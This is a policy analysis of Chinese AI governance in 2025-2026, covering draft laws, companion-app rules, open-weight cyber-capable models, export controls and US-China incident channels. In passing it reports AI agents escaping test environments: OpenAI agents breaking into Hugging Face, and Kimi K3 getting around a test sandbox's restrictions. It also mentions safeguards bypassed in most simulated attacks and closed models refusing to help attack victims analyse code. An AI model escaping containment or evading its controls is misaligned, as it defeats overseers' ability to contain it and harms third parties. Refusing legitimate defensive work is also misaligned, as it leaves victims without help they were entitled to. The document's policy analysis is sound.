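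The draft also deals with agents that move between apps. The scholars ask whether a user's consent is enough to give an agent access to another company's platform, for example to book a taxi, when the platform blocks it. Companies that own large platforms want to decide who gets access, while companies that sell agents need it. Some of the biggest Chinese groups both own platforms and sell agents.

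### Who pays when AI causes harm

The courts have moved ahead of the legislature on liability. In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI, which Yablonskaya (2026) analyses in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Providers of generative AI that is purely software are liable for harm only if they were at fault. The court takes a harsher approach to AI in a physical body, such as a robot.

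If a chatbot invents a fact and a user loses money by relying on it, a court would therefore have to examine whether the provider took proper care. This is close to the negligence standard that Angela Zhang saw in the Interim Measures of 2023, and it suits developers because no language model is free of errors. But the official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as their systems become more autonomous, so a company selling an agent that can spend money should expect to be held to a higher standard than one selling a chatbot.

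Open-source developers present a separate problem because they often earn nothing from their users and cannot supervise them. The CASS group's second version, from 2024, would let some of them reduce or escape liability. A developer who gave away a component would have to explain its functions and risks clearly, and one who gave away a whole system would have to show that it had a proper compliance programme. This approach is sensible for ordinary software but less convincing for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because explaining that risk clearly does not prevent the misuse.

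### Zhou Hui's case for an early law

Zhou Hui, who led the CASS draft, is deputy director of the academy's office for cyber and information law. He argued for passing a comprehensive law soon in a long essay from late 2025, according to Concordia AI's summary.

Zhou considers the present rules fragmented. They combine high-level principles, rules for particular sectors and low-ranking administrative regulations. Zhou thinks this weakens implementation and coordination, and leaves it unclear which authority is in charge. For instance, an agent that gives medical advice and then buys the medicine could fall under the CAC, the health authorities and the market regulator at once.

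Zhou also rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. A faulty product can be withdrawn, but AI may create risks throughout the economy before anyone has agreed on how to control it. The proposed law would cover AI systems from design and training to retirement. It would promote development, prevent risk, and stop companies and public bodies from using AI to expand their power improperly. Zhou adds that a country with its own AI law will have more say over international rules.

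For the most extreme risks, Zhou proposes a "safety valve". After passing the general law, China would explicitly authorize the State Council to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. This power would be subject to strict conditions so that officials could not abuse it. Zhou cites leading scientists who warn that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could threaten human survival.

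The proposal would fill a gap. The CAC can already suspend a public chatbot, but the Interim Measures do not apply to a model that a company is still testing. Under the Shanghai AI Lab framework, the developer decides whether a model has crossed a red line. Zhou would give that decision to the State Council, which has the further advantage of being above ministries with competing interests.

Using the power would be difficult, though. The State Council would have to know that a laboratory had built something dangerous, and Chinese rules do not require the regular red teaming that might reveal it. The incident reports that Wang asked for in November would help, particularly if they became compulsory. Someone would also have to write the conditions for using the power. A fixed test score is clear, but developers can train a model to stay below it. A general phrase such as "serious danger" is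 harder to evade, but officials can misuse it more easily.

A Chinese suspension would not stop laboratories elsewhere, either. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report in November 2025 that called on countries to agree on emergency procedures through the United Nations, including suspending model deployment and risky experiments. They presented it at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the CAC, but noted that the official accounts of the main sessions did not discuss AI safety.

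Zhou accepts that Chinese lawyers have not agreed on the need for a comprehensive law.

### Why others would wait

In April 2026, the month of the Nanjing draft, Chinese state media carried two articles against a unified law. One argued that conditions were "not ripe", and the other that a systematic AI law was "not advisable". According to AI Safety in China's summary, their main reason was that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

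This is a strong objection to a detailed code. If the legislature had defined a dangerous model in 2023 by its size or the computing power used to train it, the definition might be out of date by now. Departmental rules are much quicker to write and revise, as the CAC showed with generative AI that year. The objection is much weaker against a short basic law of the Nanjing type, which leaves the details to ministries. But under such a law the ministries would keep most of their present power, and the poor coordination Zhou complains about could continue.

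Waiting for a national law also has drawbacks. Ministries can set only small fines on their own authority, such as those in the 2022 algorithm rules, and their rules can't easily give the State Council the power to halt research. Only a national law could set much larger penalties designed for AI and make clear who decides in an emergency.

The two articles are weak evidence of what the leadership wants. State media sometimes publish competing expert opinions, and only three months later the NDRC promised to speed up the law. Either officials had changed their minds or they had not yet agreed.

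He Bo makes a milder case for relying on present rules. He directs CAICT's Internet Law Research Center, which wrote the 2017 book with Tencent. In an interview with the newspaper *Time Weekly* (2026), he said that China's basic legal framework for AI had taken shape and that the main task was to put it into effect. The framework includes the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as well as departmental rules for particular uses. He also thought that regulators were responding to new products more and more quickly.

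In 2017 the centre warned against regulating too early. He Bo now places AI at the critical point of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is about to become too established to control easily. In a sense He Bo argues for acting at once, but by enforcing existing law. In the interview, He Bo also identifies problems that enforcement alone can't solve, such as gaps in civil liability and inconsistent standards across courts. The Supreme People's Court took up liability a few weeks later.

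New measures on AI ethics reviews support He Bo's view that ministries can do a lot without a general law. MIIT and nine other bodies issued them on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to examine AI projects before they begin, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The measures therefore apply to research, which the Interim Measures exempt.

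Their effect will depend on who does the reviewing. An institution may hire an outside service centre, but the same centre may not carry out both reviews of a project. CAICT has announced that it will explore setting up such a centre and help write the supporting standards. It would then help define what counts as a good review and could also earn money from carrying out reviews.

### What DeepSeek and Alibaba's researchers defended

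Company researchers entered the debate in October 2025 with an article in the journal *Science*. Zhu and colleagues, including authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, described Chinese AI regulation as a system with six pillars. They defended its exemptions and asked for greater clarity.

The exemptions are valuable to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish open-weight models and can do much of the work without a filing under the research exemption. Angela Zhang regards that exemption as a gap in safety. Whether it is wise depends largely on where one expects the danger. Exempting research is safe if AI mostly harms people who use finished products, but rules that apply only once a service is public come too late if a model can escape, or if its developer can publish the weights before anyone has tested it properly.

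The request for clarity does not necessarily mean support for a national law, because a court, an official guideline or a revised departmental rule could also settle whether an exemption applies. A general law might help companies by replacing overlapping procedures, as the Zhejiang scholars propose, or it might add permits, as the CASS scholars propose. A sensible company's position would depend on the law's contents, so it would be a mistake to describe Chinese companies as simply for or against an AI law.

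The article deserves some trust, since its authors know how the rules work in practice. But those from DeepSeek and Alibaba work for companies that have to obey the rules, and the same officials can tighten them. They had little to gain from criticising the rules harshly in a foreign journal.

### The rules on AI companions

The rules on AI companions are an example of what the present system can do without an AI law. They officially cover "anthropomorphic AI interaction services". The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July.

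The CAC had reasons to regulate companion apps. These apps remember their users, answer at any hour and may make money by keeping people talking. Some users may be children, and others may confide in the chatbot during a crisis.

The comparison below follows AI Safety in China's reading of the two texts.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (Art. 2) | All "human-like" AI | Services with "continuous emotional interaction"; tutoring bots and productivity assistants are excluded |
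| Encouraged uses (Art. 6) | Culture and care of the elderly | Adds childcare and support for people with special needs |
| Users in danger, such as those considering suicide (Art. 13) | A person takes over the conversation | "Necessary intervention measures", including help, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
| Modes for minors (Art. 14) | One | Several, for different ages; parents must consent for children under 14 |
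| Virtual relatives and partners for minors (Art. 14) | No complete ban | Banned |
| Harmful content for minors (Art. 8) | No specific ban | Banned if it may encourage unsafe behaviour, extreme emotions or bad habits, or otherwise harm health |

The narrower scope probably helps the largest companies most. A general assistant that writes emails and summarises documents can now stay outside the rules, even if it has a friendly manner, while a specialist companion app cannot. The boundary will still cause arguments, because people also tell their troubles to ordinary assistants. A student might start by asking a tutoring bot about algebra and end up talking to it every night about being lonely, though the exclusion was presumably meant only for the tutoring.

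The most serious concession is the change to the duty in an emergency. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user was in grave danger. MiniMax's service has about 20 million monthly users, so if even one in a thousand had such a conversation each month, the company would need enough trained staff to handle 20,000 a month, at all hours. The final text lets the company respond in other ways, possibly including an automatic message with a helpline number, but also requires it to contact someone close to the user.

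It is unclear which version would protect people better. A trained counsellor could do far more than an automatic message, but a company under pressure might have given the job to content moderators without that training, who could make things worse by handling a conversation badly. Contacting a guardian is also risky when the guardian is the cause of the distress. The final text leaves companies to decide much of this themselves.

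The provisions on children became stricter at the same time. A provider may no longer offer a 15-year-old a virtual girlfriend, even with a parent's permission. To comply, it has to identify which users are minors and build and maintain several versions of the service for them. The same rules now encourage companion services for childcare but ban virtual family members for minors, so a robot may presumably read a child bedtime stories as long as it does not present itself as a relative.

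### How much the companies changed

The softened clauses were the ones that would have cost companies most, which fits the theory that industry persuaded the CAC. The 2023 chatbot rules had lost their least workable demands in the same way. But Concordia AI had predicted this from the December draft, reasoning that some requirements would be hard to implement at scale. If outsiders could see the problem in advance, the CAC and its four partner agencies may have seen it too, and companies perhaps only had to confirm it.

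The final text also contains much language that favours the industry. The second chapter, previously headed "service regulation", is now headed "service promotion and regulation". The change signals that officials should treat companions as a legitimate business, though it doesn't relieve anyone of a duty. Tencent made the same case for deep synthesis in a report six years earlier, although many others, including the NDRC, now want the same thing for AI in general.

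Companies had much less success, if they tried at all, with the rules on minors. Child protection rules are hard to lobby against in any country, and the Chinese state had already restricted how long minors may play online games. A company would have found it much harder to publicly defend selling romantic companions to children than to argue that no business can put a counsellor behind every chatbot.

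ByteDance and Alibaba both withdrew features before the 15 July deadline, so even the softened rules affected what large companies were willing to offer. The companies may have withdrawn the features because they would have been illegal under the new rules, or only because checking users' ages and monitoring their conversations would have cost more than the features earned.

The ethics measures, issued eight days before the companion rules, became stricter after public comment. The draft required institutions to set up an ethics committee only "where conditions permit". The final version dropped those words, which would have given small companies an easy excuse not to set one up. Companies therefore could not assume that public comment would lead to concessions like those the CAC made on companions.

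The CAC may also return to the subject. At the November briefing, Wang promised more guidance and intervention against AI addiction and emotional dependence on AI, and better psychological support. The rules of April 2026 still allow adults to have a virtual partner, so any further restriction would affect them.

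## 2026: Open models, export controls and the call to slow down

In 2026 Chinese officials and companies also had to decide what to do about models that can break into computer systems. Unlike AI companions, which mainly put their own users at risk, these models can harm people who may never have used AI. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build a sophisticated cyberattack from start to finish by itself. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. On 29 September *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), said that similar models had arrived.

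One of them came from Z.ai, which lets anyone download its models' weights. Its previous model, GLM-5.2, was already almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The figure comes from general benchmarks, so a particular skill may take longer to spread. But a three-month lag leaves governments very little time to write rules after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed American model and before it reaches a free Chinese one.

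Both the US and Chinese governments considered restricting foreign access to their countries' best models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release. It had withdrawn the order by 6 July, when a Shenzhen trade bulletin listed the withdrawal. By then Chinese officials were discussing similar limits with Chinese companies.

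### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, who directs its products and AI strategy, said in a November 2025 interview that a company can become famous by publishing a model and then charge customers to use it online. Li also thought Americans would not accept a paid service from a Chinese company that kept its models closed. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites the interview as evidence that companies do not need pressure from Beijing to publish weights.

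ByteDance, by contrast, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only as an online service. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about revenue from paid access.

The state has its own reasons to support open models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. (Raschka's three-month figure is for finished models, not the resources for building the next ones.) When a company publishes its weights, developers elsewhere improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can also run the model offline on secret data. They need not fear being cut off by a foreign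 supplier, a concern that the American order of June made easier to understand.

Open models may also spread Chinese rules. The law professor Zhang Huibin argued in June that countries which adopt them will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them.

The companies' main safety argument for open models is that defenders can inspect them, modify them and run them on their own machines. They gained a good example in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. Closed models may refuse to examine attack code, even for the victim of the attack.

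In a second example, Z.ai worked with universities and security firms, including a Tencent laboratory, and used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). More than 1,000 were medium or high risk. This is useful work, but Z.ai and its partners did it before the public could download the weights, so it is better evidence for giving defenders early access than for giving everyone the model.

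### What the critics fear

Critics point out that users can remove an open model's safeguards, as Tse and colleagues explain, and that nobody can recall published weights. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the problem of recall in May at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Once people have changed the weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can trace them.

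The scholar Huang Li wants a negative list of models that companies may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the second criterion would have barred the publication of GLM-5.3 and probably most capable coding models, because fixing vulnerabilities requires finding them.

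A senior engineer at Z.ai replied to Cheung and Wang in July that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models. Hardware is a barrier, since KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for that model at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle.

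The reply is more convincing about hostile states than about criminals. A gang can rent a server for a few days, and one successful attack on a hospital or factory would make the rent worthwhile. The gang's model also only has to be good enough to beat the victim's defences, even if better models exist.

### How Z.ai and Moonshot released their models

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. The company said it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first because the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that trusted partners could use the model in the meantime. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, after what Z.ai called two extra weeks of comprehensive safety assessment.

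*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory before Z.ai had publicly justified delaying a release on safety grounds. It also lists Z.ai's protections, which were a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. The two systems protect the version on Z.ai's own servers. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the refusal training, and can try to remove it with further training.

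Z.ai's own figures show why it hesitated.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

The model improved most at turning a flaw into a working attack, which is the harder and more dangerous step. By the same figures, it was slightly better than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but still worse than both at exploiting them.

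According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) (Z.ai releases the GLM-5.3 weights), the licence also requires a security review, but only for organisations that have yearly revenue above $10 billion and want to sell access to the model. This requirement will not deter criminals, but it could stop a giant cloud company from offering GLM-5.3 without proper safeguards. It could also protect Z.ai from its largest competitors.

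The release looks a lot like what Shanghai AI Lab's framework calls for in its yellow zone, which is stronger safeguards and release in stages. But the controlled stage lasted only two weeks. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, found that simple techniques still got past the safeguards in at least 64 per cent of simulated attacks. They accept that the model can also help defenders.

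Moonshot moved faster with Kimi K3, announcing it on 16 July and publishing the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. In August the model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, too late to affect the release. A staged release gives testers a chance to find such behaviour while the developer can still act on it.

### Xi's speech at the World AI Conference

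On 17 July, ten days before Moonshot published those weights, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with his first keynote in the conference's nine years. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists the four points he set out as openness and shared development, safety and control, respect for different cultures, and global governance by consensus. On safety and control, Xi asked the authorities to watch for risks that arise inside AI systems as well as those that follow from their use. He said AI should "always remain under human control".

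Xi also used the speech to support the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries had signed its founding agreement the day before. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Open models suit this plan because China can offer them to poorer countries at almost no extra cost.

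Visitors to the conference disagreed about how much the attention to safety meant. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks groundbreaking and thought Chinese views had changed a great deal in a year. He described a growing network of institutes in which Shanghai AI Lab builds the tools for testing advanced models, while Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for. The main weakness he noted is that Shanghai AI Lab develops models of its own, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to another company's model before release.

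Alvin Wang Graylin was less impressed. The leading companies he met generally treated safety as a matter of obeying government rules, and already found those rules burdensome. His contacts close to the regulators defined safety mainly as security and control of information. Graylin therefore expects proposals about AI escaping human control to make little progress in China, but thinks joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has a better chance.

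The two accounts fit together fairly well, since Triolo mostly describes institutes and Graylin mostly describes companies and regulators. Xi's words matter for both, because officials who want to fund tests for loss of control and companies that want to keep publishing model weights can now quote him.

### From private talks to a draft list

While Xi was promising openness, the Ministry of Commerce was asking companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limits. The ministry led the talks, which had begun in June, and the NDRC also took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

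Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. They had also raised the idea of limiting funding for AI start-ups and of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises further details that the *Financial Times* reported later that month. The ministry had talked to the companies about transferring key training data abroad and about whether foreigners should be able to download weights. It did not plan to stop overseas customers from using the models online.

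The laboratory leaders Graylin met in Shanghai reported no government pressure to close their models. Graylin suggested that the companies had not yet heard about the planned restriction, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that it was narrower than people assumed.

Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, had already proposed tiered controls to officials at the court's roundtable in May. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file with the authorities, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Companies would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security. By 27 July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining this sort of system to a general audience.

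The official text followed on 16 October. In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November.

One requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the deal with the Ministry of Commerce, with details including the buyer, country, purpose and expected price. This covers sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad and cases where the technology's owner comes under foreign control. It also covers deals that were already under way. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

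### What the controls cover

The draft's AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a licence. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

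A company's duties depend as much on how it takes a model abroad as on the model itself. The table is based on the explanation the commerce ministry's spokesperson gave the same day.

| What the company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
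| Publishes AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar relief |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Needs an export licence |
| Exports AI technology that generates and alters malicious code | Banned |

The controls also exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so they do not cover GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The spokesperson said automatic licences would in practice let companies export as soon as they filed.

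Early experience supports this. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration took at most six days. But registering under the temporary rule is simpler than getting a licence, so the permanent system may not be as quick.

### Safety or national advantage

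The spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for listing AI. Terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups could use software that writes and changes malicious code to attack power supplies, weapons makers or government systems. The ministry wanted to prevent this and to keep AI under human control, the same aim Xi had stated in July.

Parts of the list fit that explanation because they cover technology that is obviously open to misuse, whichever country develops it. Besides the ban on malicious code, the draft would restrict AI that helps find software vulnerabilities and would ban exports of some technology for handling dangerous microbes.

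Much of the rest of the list seems meant more to protect a technological lead. A more efficient solar cell, for example, does not help anyone break into a power station, though the ministry argues that solar technology also has military uses. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who openly defend the list as a way to stop core technologies from leaving the country. They argue that China used to depend on foreign technology and now has plenty of its own to protect.

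The spokesperson also promised to take technologies off the list as they become outdated. This makes sense if the purpose is to stay ahead, but less so if it is to prevent harm, because a tool for attacking hospitals can remain dangerous long after better ones exist, especially where hospitals run old software.

The treatment of open models is the hardest part to explain as a safety measure. If the ministry fears that criminals will obtain a model that can find vulnerabilities, open publication is the easiest way for them to get it. Yet a company that publishes such a model would receive an automatic licence, while a company that installs it for a single known customer abroad might have to apply for an ordinary licence. The ban on malicious-code technology could close part of this gap, but it is unclear whether the ban covers a general-purpose model that can also write attack code.

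Parameter counts do not measure danger well either. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 matches the leading models' general ability with fewer parameters, so a size limit alone might miss it. The alternative test of world-leading ability is more useful, provided officials choose abilities that matter for safety. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets by rank, which again suggests concern for China's lead.

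The ministry may see no need to choose between these motives. The word *anquan* covers both, and Trivium China says Beijing is trying to balance competitiveness, security risk and controllability. But the choice affects foreign users and governments. A country worried about misuse would want to know how China tests a model before its release, and it would learn very little about that from an export licence based on size and rank.

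### What the companies obtained

Companies' role in these rules is unusually well documented. The ministry's spokesperson said officials had "fully listened" to the main companies before publication and had asked research institutes and industry bodies to assess the proposals. In 2023, most companies had lobbied quietly against a draft the CAC had already published.

| Idea reported in July | Result in October |
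|---|---|
| Limit foreign downloads of weights | Automatic licences for open-source release |
| Restrict overseas access to the most advanced models | Online access outside the controls |
| Limit transfers of key training data | Ban on exporting core technology of models trained on sensitive national data |
| Keep foreign buyers from acquiring leading start-ups | Registration when control passes to a foreign owner |
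| Treat leaks as a national security offence; limit start-up funding | Neither appears in the announcement |

The first two results helped almost everyone in the industry. Z.ai and DeepSeek can keep publishing weights, and ByteDance can sell access to its closed models. This is worth a lot of money because, as Graylin found, Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI and foreign demand has become the companies' main source of growth.

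The rule for overseas clouds may favour the largest companies. Alibaba has data centres abroad and could often use the automatic licence, while a start-up that rents servers may have to wait for an ordinary one.

However, companies now have to tell the ministry about deals they could previously keep private, and founders may find it harder to sell to a foreign buyer. The ministry can also change the list later, so a company planning a very capable model can't be sure that today's terms will still apply when the model is ready.

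The companies were probably not responsible for all the concessions. The July options came from unnamed sources and may never have been firm plans. Limits on downloads would also have contradicted Xi's speech and weakened the offer to developing countries, whatever Alibaba or Z.ai told the ministry. Graylin's third suggestion, that officials had always intended something narrower, fits the October text well.

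Officials adopted Chen Bing's general idea of using export controls for frontier technology but left out his stricter condition, a security assessment before an open release. The companies kept their most important business. This outcome is consistent with company influence, but the ministry has not published what anyone said in the meetings.

### Chinese answers to Amodei's call

In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state newspaper *Global Times* described the call as a Cold War tactic.

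Their suspicion had some basis in what Amodei wrote. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) points out that he wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and still supported export controls on advanced chips. A slowdown could give a company that is behind time to catch up, but Beijing has little reason to agree to one that comes with a promise to preserve the leader's advantage.

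Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. He described AI as a core part of Chinese sovereignty and said Beijing would not put that at risk after spending years narrowing the gap. China's latest five-year plan also relies on companies and factories adopting AI, so a slowdown could conflict with domestic as well as foreign policy.

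People at Chinese laboratories had made a related complaint to Graylin in July, before Amodei's call. They argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because a laboratory short of chips is more likely to skimp on testing. The argument has some merit, since testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of computing power. But a company could just as easily use extra chips to train a stronger model, and the argument would be more persuasive if the laboratories promised to use a share of the chips for safety work.

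Chinese officials take some of the same dangers seriously. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for much stronger AI security. Both models are American, so a reader could take the article as a case for faster Chinese development as easily as for restraint.

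A day later TC260 released version 3.0 of its Safety Governance Framework, which includes warnings about agents and self-improving AI. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. They agree fairly closely on what could go wrong, but disagree on whether to slow the technology down and who would set the terms.

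Beijing has preferred to regulate particular products. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment describes this approach as step by step, and sees its focus shifting this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. Wang also doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control. Su is more optimistic about China, because its central authorities control infrastructure and business more directly and might be able to respond faster.

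In November Amodei published more detailed proposals for American legislation and said he opposed a general pause. This answers one objection, since Beijing would not have to stop development altogether, but it does not address the complaint about chips.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi met in May 2026 and again in late September. The first meeting does not seem to have produced rules for advanced models, because Triolo, writing after the Shanghai conference, expected officials to discuss such rules for the first time in September. Trump was an unlikely partner for an agreement on extreme risks, having called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" about a week before the second meeting.

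According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the September talks still led China and the United States to set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Chan's slightly more cautious account from 16 October describes progress towards a notification mechanism for incidents that could threaten national security. The two countries had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

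The channel resembles an idea Graylin heard in Shanghai. Participants at a session on cooperation argued that countries with different laws can still agree on what counts as an incident, how to report one and which reports are urgent. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies tried to avoid dangerous misunderstandings while remaining rivals.

If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's network, Washington might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the Chinese state, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. Something similar had already happened inside the United States in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

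This arrangement doesn't require either government to slow down or accept the other's safety tests, which probably made it easier to agree on. But Beijing can warn Washington about an escape only if the developer notices it and reports it quickly, and the incident reports the NDRC asked for in November may remain voluntary.
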